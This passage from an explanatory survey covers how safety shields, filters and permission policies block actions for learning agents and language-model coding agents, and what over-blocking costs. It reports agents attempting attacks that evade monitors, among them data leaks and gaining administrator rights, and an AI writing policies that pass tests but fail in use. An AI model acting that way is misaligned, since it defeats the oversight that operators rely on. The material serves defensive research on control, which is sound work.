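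The lemma also covers limits on an average. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot must reach its goal in at most five moves on average. Their controller lets it start by going south, which gets it to the goal in 3.5 moves on average, or east, which gets it there in 5. Removing either option leaves a controller that still meets the limit.

A δ-shield has no such guarantee to preserve, and simplifying it can force agents to take more risk. In the three-stage example, simplification could leave only the risky action in each of the first two stages. Every agent would then face a 27.1% risk, whereas a careful agent under the original shield could keep its risk at 10%. The δ-shield's calculations assume that the safest action remains available later, but simplification may remove it. Designers should therefore compute the highest risk under the finished controller, much as the tool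 for ε-optimal trees computes the value of each finished tree.

The lemma's converse fails because there is no longer a single exact controller that contains every safe one. This also affects fidelity, which measures a simpler controller against the exact one. The two saturated shields in the table each permit three state-action pairs at the two junctions, and they have two of those pairs in common. Each therefore has a fidelity of 67% when measured against the other, although neither is a simplification of the other. A designer has to choose one sound controller as the baseline and state which one it is. Dräger and colleagues prove that choosing the most permissive one by minimising a penalty for blocked actions is NP-hard.

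### Keeping a risk budget

The impossibility proof assumes that the agent reveals only its choice at the junction it reaches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by making the agent declare its plans for both. They add a risk budget to each state. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every state that may follow, under two conditions:

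- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no more than the current budget.
- No state gets a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

In the junction problem, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to one junction, where it goes, and 0% to the other, where it waits. It can also assign 50% to each and toss a coin. It cannot assign 100% to both, so it cannot plan to go at both. The budget therefore permits all the acceptable policies and no others.

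Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that acts on the state and its budget stays within the threshold, and that the best such policy is as good as the best acceptable policy in the original problem. The method requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety and never underestimating the lowest achievable risks. The usual algorithm approaches these risks from below, so the researchers use one that also gives an upper bound. Overestimating the risk may reduce the reward but does not break the guarantee, so this is another conservative approximation.

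The budget makes the agent's learning problem larger. In tests with thresholds from 0.1% to 5%, the shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training, including in a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states. They learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when the safe route was a long detour.

A simpler option is to divide the threshold among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the total risk stays within the threshold if a backup policy is safe enough from every starting state and the steps' allowances add up to no more than the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, for example, the first step could get 0.5%, the second 0.25% and so on. In an endless run, the allowances must shrink towards zero, so the shield eventually becomes almost as strict as one that accepts no risk.

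When the probabilities are unknown, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate the future cost of each action. It guarantees a limit on the average cost instead of the probability of a violation, and this guarantee weakens as the network's estimates get worse. The best reward provably remains achievable if the environment is deterministic.

### Learning the probabilities

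*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The program estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A robust shield uses the worst values in each range. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action until more data bring the top of the range below 20%.

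Even with perfect estimates, this shield would not guarantee the threshold for a whole run, because it does not account for risks already taken and counts only the risk over a fixed number of future steps. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the safest action and any that are almost as safe. During training, the agent also ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks a random action, because a strict shield could otherwise keep it from ever collecting the data that would relax the shield.

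The number of steps the shield looks ahead has a large effect. In one benchmark, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed danger. In another, it collects rewards near a gravity well. The threshold is 5%, and the percentages are the share of the trained agents' episodes that were unsafe.

| Steps ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe |
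|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 125 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 5.21 | 2.7% |

Not knowing the probabilities also reduces reward. Near the gravity well, a shield computed from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield that looked 100 steps ahead was about as safe, but the reward was less than half as high. In a third benchmark, where an aircraft had to avoid another that moved at random, about 8% of episodes were unsafe however far the shield looked ahead.

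### A limit on over-blocking

Conformal calibration limits how many hazards a filter accepts. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) instead limits how readily a filter blocks safe commands. Its filter predicts the state that a proposed command would lead to, then samples N sequences of further commands from there. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter stores it as a backup and lets the command through. Otherwise it follows the backup from an earlier step.

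The filter lets a command through only after finding a safe way to continue, so safety does not depend on chance in the sampling. If the filter fails to find a safe continuation that exists, it blocks a safe command. This argument holds only if the model is exact and has no randomness, the filter accepts a first command, and the backups end in a state where the system can stay safe, such as standing still.

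The limit on over-blocking has two settings, ε and β. If

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

and the filter intervenes, then with a probability of at least 1 − β, no more than a share ε of the sequences it could have drawn were safe. Here ε measures missed opportunities and not accepted risk. With ε = 10% and β = 10^−16, the filter needs 757 samples.

The toy car, with its brakes working again, shows how weak this limit can be. At gap 6 and speed 2, accelerating is safe, but only if the car then brakes three times in a row. If the filter draws three further actions at random, only one of the 27 possible sequences (3.7%) is safe. That is less than 10%, so a filter could block this safe action every time and still meet the limit.

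How often the filter intervenes depends more on how it draws its samples than on how many it draws. Park and colleagues tested a robot at every position on a fine grid around some obstacles. With 757 samples, a method that searches several directions at once intervened at 4,672 positions, compared with 5,730 for one that concentrates on a single direction. With ten times as many samples, the first method still intervened at 4,549.

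The filter was also tested on vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, with 100 cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, there were collisions in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, there were none, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. With five vehicles, it therefore intervened in 23 cases that would have ended without a collision.

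## What does over-blocking cost in use?

Blocking a safe action does not hurt performance if another action works as well, but it can make the whole task fail, as when the 3-node rule leaves the car stuck at gap 5. Counting blocked actions does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have to run the system and measure what it achieves.

### Learning under a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield can make an agent learn faster, even though the agent learns by trying actions and the shield blocks some of them. They trained agents on six small grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of traps or getting away from a faster robot. The agents see only part of their situation, and most of the reward comes at the end of a task. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and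 permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. It also blocks moves into dead ends, from which the agent can no longer be sure of reaching its goal.

In the maze, an agent that acts at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it finds the reward early in training and can learn from it.

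The benefit varies between tasks. When the agent has to escape the faster robot, acting at random gets it to the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield barely improves the behaviour the agent finally learns. The shield seldom restricts the agent in this task, and the collisions it prevents would be very unlikely without it. Two of the five learning algorithms had difficulty finding the best behaviour even with a shield.

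If a shield is too conservative, Carr and colleagues suggest using it early in training and then removing it. They tried both switching it off suddenly and fading it out by applying it with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation, out of 5,000, for one of the algorithms.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
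| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was phased out earned about as much reward as agents that kept it. Switching the shield off suddenly worked less well because those agents had relied on it to correct them and had never learned which actions to avoid.

Removing the shield, even gradually, ends the safety guarantee. The proof covers only agents that choose from the permitted actions, and nothing restricts an agent to those actions once the shield is gone. The figure of five remaining violations applies only to these agents in these tests. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for cases where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not safety-critical. In safety-critical cases, a designer would have to verify the trained agent itself before removing the shield.

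These experiments compare using a shield with using none. They show that blocking unsafe actions and dead ends can help an agent learn. They don't show that blocking safe actions does little harm, because they don't compare a strict shield with a permissive one.

### What a stricter filter costs

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares filters of different strictness. A simulated humanoid robot has to walk at a given speed without entering a region that represents the space around a person. The standard filter limits how fast the robot may approach the region. A smaller α makes this filter stricter, and at α = 0 it blocks every command to move closer. FAITH is a learned filter, and the agent trains with it in place. Each row covers 4,096 runs, and the return is the total reward.

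| Filter | Safe runs | Return | Share of unfiltered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 100% |
| Standard, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 98% |
| Standard, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 97% |
| Standard, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 90% |
| Standard, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 86% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 97% |

Going from no filter to α = 1 prevents nearly all violations and lowers the return by only 3%. Reducing α to 0.1 cuts the number of unsafe runs from about 12 to 2 but lowers the return by another 7%. Reducing α to 0 lowers the return again without any measured gain in safety.

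FAITH does better partly because the agent learns to work with the filter. In a separate test with a simulated car, the average return was 19.20 when the agent trained through the filter and 8.96 when it did not. The filter alone did not cause this loss, because a new agent trained through a finished FAITH filter reached 18.46. In a simpler test, with a point moving along a line, training without the filter made the return only about 4% worse. Testing a filter on an agent that trained without it can therefore overstate how much the filter has to reduce the return.

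Staying safe can still lower the return of an agent that has adapted. In a harder version of the humanoid task, the robot is pushed at the start of each run. FAITH kept 85.45% of these runs safe, compared with 84.52% for the standard filter at α = 0, but its return was lower, at 80.0 against 115.5. After a strong push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned filter has no formal safety guarantee, so these percentages are only test results.

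### Recovering freedom by inference

A controller often blocks safe actions because it has to allow for conditions that observation could rule out. Suppose the toy car's controller has no information about whether the road is wet. To be safe either way, it can permit only the 84 state-action pairs that are safe on a wet road. If it can infer from the car's movements that the road is dry, it can permit all 102. But if the inference is wrong, one of the 18 restored pairs may cause a crash.

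A belief-space safety filter treats the robot's beliefs about others as part of the state and accounts for the robot learning more as it watches them. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (June 2026) tested such a filter on a simulated vehicle that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move much faster, and may be heading for any of nine points. The filter ignores a possibility once the vehicle considers it unlikely enough, and the limit for the choice between pedestrian and rider is a probability of 20%.

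Hu ran 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to cause collisions, and compared the filter with one that ignores beliefs.

| Filter | Trials without a safety failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores beliefs | 77.7% | 37.6% |
| Uses beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |

Trials that took longer than ten seconds did not count as completed. Over-blocking may not explain all of the large recovery in task success. An exact filter that ignored beliefs would be slow but safe, whereas the one tested failed in more than a fifth of the trials. Both filters are neural networks that approximate the exact solution, and the weaker one may have approximated it badly.

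The remaining failures come mostly from the vehicle's wrong beliefs about what the person will do. In a larger test of 20,000 trials, the person did something the vehicle had ruled out in 475 trials, and 338 of these ended in a safety failure. Only 100 of the other 19,525 trials ended in one. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the vehicle's inference will hold, and certified the filter only for situations that pass this check. In the roughly 5% that do not pass, the vehicle has to hand control to a person or use a more cautious filter.

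With the check, 107 of 20,000 trials failed. If the true failure rate were above 0.79%, the chance of seeing so few failures would be at most 1 in 100,000, so Hu certifies a safety level of 99.21%. Without the check, the same calculation gives 97.34%. A stricter filter could also raise the certified level, but it would refuse many more starting situations.

The certificate covers ten seconds of driving against one fixed opponent, starting from situations like those in the test. It also assumes that the filter does not change how people behave around the vehicle. For example, the figure might no longer apply if pedestrians learned that the vehicle always gives way.

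### A short allowlist

Software agents built on language models write and run commands on a computer, for example to repair a program or investigate a fault. Their controller is a permission policy, which decides which commands may take effect. It is easier to make this policy non-blocking than a car's controller, because denying a command usually changes nothing. Over-blocking therefore tends to prevent useful work rather than reduce safety, although an outage can get worse while an agent waits.

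Nobody can list every harmless action, so an allowlist permits a few kinds that the designer considers harmless and blocks everything else. If the designer is right about each entry, the list is a conservative approximation of the set of all harmless actions.

An entry may be harmless in one state and harmful in another. In an example simplified from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a status report and sends it to an outside website, but it must never send out the company's inventory.

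| Action | Report without inventory data | Report with inventory data |
|---|---|---|
| Add a status line | Harmless | Harmless |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Harmless | Harmless |
| Upload the report | Harmless | Leak |

The exact controller permits five of these six pairs. A plain allowlist has no memory, so it must treat each action the same way in both columns. The list "add, copy" is safe and permits four of the five pairs, a fidelity of 80%, but the agent can never deliver its report. The list "add, upload" is also safe if the report starts without inventory data, because the agent can then never put any in.

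Merging the two lists permits copying and then uploading, which leaks the inventory. Merging fails, as it did at the fork, because the controller cannot observe the state. A team can therefore make a safe list unsafe by adding one entry that looks harmless.

### Proving that a change stays within bounds

Agents that run for a long time often need new permissions. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in restricted environments, includes a program that checks proposed changes to a policy. According to NVIDIA, the program either proves that the permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or identifies a specific action that exceeds it.

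*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method, which uses containment queries. A logic solver searches for an action that the new policy permits but the boundary forbids. If no such action exists, the new policy is contained in the boundary. Suppose the boundary allows connections to two websites, and a proposed rule allows every address that ends in the same company name. The solver would return a third address with that ending as a counterexample.

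By the subset lemma, every policy inside a safe boundary is also safe. The solver's proof covers the permissions in the model, including those that connected services add. It assumes that the model matches what the system enforces, and it does not show that the boundary itself is safe. In the example above, a policy that leaks the inventory would pass if the boundary permitted both copying and uploading.

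A containment proof also gives no information about lost work, because a policy that permits nothing is contained in every boundary.

### Asking a person before every change

An operator can also let the agent propose anything and have a person approve the risky actions. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft describes this approach for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent may read without asking, needs a person's approval for every change, and may not delete anything.

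Requiring human approval for every meaningful action is safe, according to Microsoft, but it "treats every change alike". Restarting a disposable test machine has to wait for approval just as restarting a critical one does, and a person is still running the system by approving each step. The risk depends on the command, its target and how good the evidence for the change is. The rule does not distinguish these cases, so it has to treat them all as the worst case requires.

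Microsoft is therefore building a separate guard that scores each change by the operation, its target and the evidence. Changes with a low score would go ahead without approval. This would give the agent more freedom, but errors would no longer be limited to blocking safe changes, because the guard could score a harmful change too low and let it through.

Other parts of the design restrict the agent's environment but let it act freely inside. The agent's commands run in an isolated virtual machine, which by default cannot connect to outside addresses. Passwords and access keys stay outside this machine, and a separate program adds them to approved requests. When the agent acts for a user, it can have only permissions that the user has, so this rule also requires one set of permissions to be a subset of another.

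Microsoft's account is based on a year of operation, not on a proof or an experiment. It gives no figures for how many harmless changes were delayed, for how long, or how many tasks failed as a result.

### A policy with memory

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues presented in November 2026, avoids some over-blocking by keeping track of where data goes. It handles each command in four steps:

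1. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" or "upload".
3. It checks each action against the policy, using labels that record how sensitive each file is.
4. It makes the changes real if the policy permits all the actions, and otherwise discards them.

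In the report example, copying the inventory also copies its label. Like the exact controller, Tether therefore permits an upload command before the copy and blocks the same command afterwards.

The translation in the second step deliberately overestimates the flow of data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it does not. Recovering the true flow of data from the recorded calls is impossible in general, so Tether allows some false alarms to avoid missing a leak.

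Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, including that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network and that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs hold for permitted sequences of actions of any length.

They cover the translated actions, not the commands themselves, so they assume that the translation misses nothing and that the operating system, the recording tool and the network filter work correctly. The labels must also be right, since the policy cannot protect a secret file labelled "public". To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations with known results and compared these with what Tether inferred, though such tests cannot prove that no errors remain.

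### How much harmless work the policy stops

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some runs the agent only did its assigned task, and in others it also attempted an attack. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. They tested it both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

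| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Auto Mode with the policy blocked fewer harmless runs overall but missed about one attack in ten.

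In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that were blocked, the agent edited a protected file although its task did not call for this, and in 7 it contacted a website that the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these blocks correct. The cautious translation caused the other 17. For example, a search through all files opens the secret ones too, so Tether treats them as read and blocks what the agent does next. By this count, over-approximation blocked only about 1% of all harmless runs, although a user whose task was stopped might count all 74 as over-blocking.

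These figures probably understate over-blocking in ordinary use. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so its error rate on new tasks may be higher. They also included only runs in which Tether could follow every action. Many real tasks need background processes or database queries, which Tether cannot yet follow in detail, so a cautious policy has to block them or ask the user.

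A replay also cannot measure task success. A blocked agent might find another permitted way to finish, in which case the block only delays it, or it might give up on a task it had almost completed. Measuring task success requires running agents live with and without the policy and comparing how many tasks they finish, as Mootz and colleagues did for the ball in the maze.

### Strictness, workarounds and checking

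A common argument against restrictive controllers is that people stop using them. An operator who sees mostly false alarms may approve every request without reading it or switch the controller off, in which case it no longer matters that the controller is safe in the model.

If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that blocks every attack and 4.7% of harmless runs will stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. Sistla and colleagues make the same point in general terms and conclude that false alarms must stay rare.

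The evidence for the second part, that people then work around the controller, is much weaker. Microsoft's account describes the burden of approving every step, but it does not measure whether people approve carelessly. Carr and colleagues suggest switching off a shield that is too conservative. In their experiment, there were 502 violations after a sudden switch-off, compared with none under the shield. But the researchers removed the shield themselves, so the experiment does not show how often frustrated users would do so, or how strict a controller has to be before they do.

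There is better evidence that programs can check rules written in a suitable language than that simple rules are easier to check. The second claim is the argument for accepting some lost freedom in return for confidence. Tether's seven proofs are one example of programs checking rules. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives as a reason for adopting the policy language Cedar that a program can always determine whether one policy permits more than another. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar tool for rules in its Common Expression Language, on the grounds that tests cannot cover every possible input and that an AI system that writes a policy to pass the existing tests may produce one that fails in use.

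These tools depend more on the policy language than on how much a policy blocks. Tether's policy is longer than a plain allowlist and permits uploads that a cautious allowlist would have to forbid, yet a computer can check its proofs. None of these proofs establishes whether people make fewer mistakes with short policies. Writing a good policy also takes work, even with proofs. Sistla and colleagues needed to revise repeatedly with the help of a language model, and they note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop.
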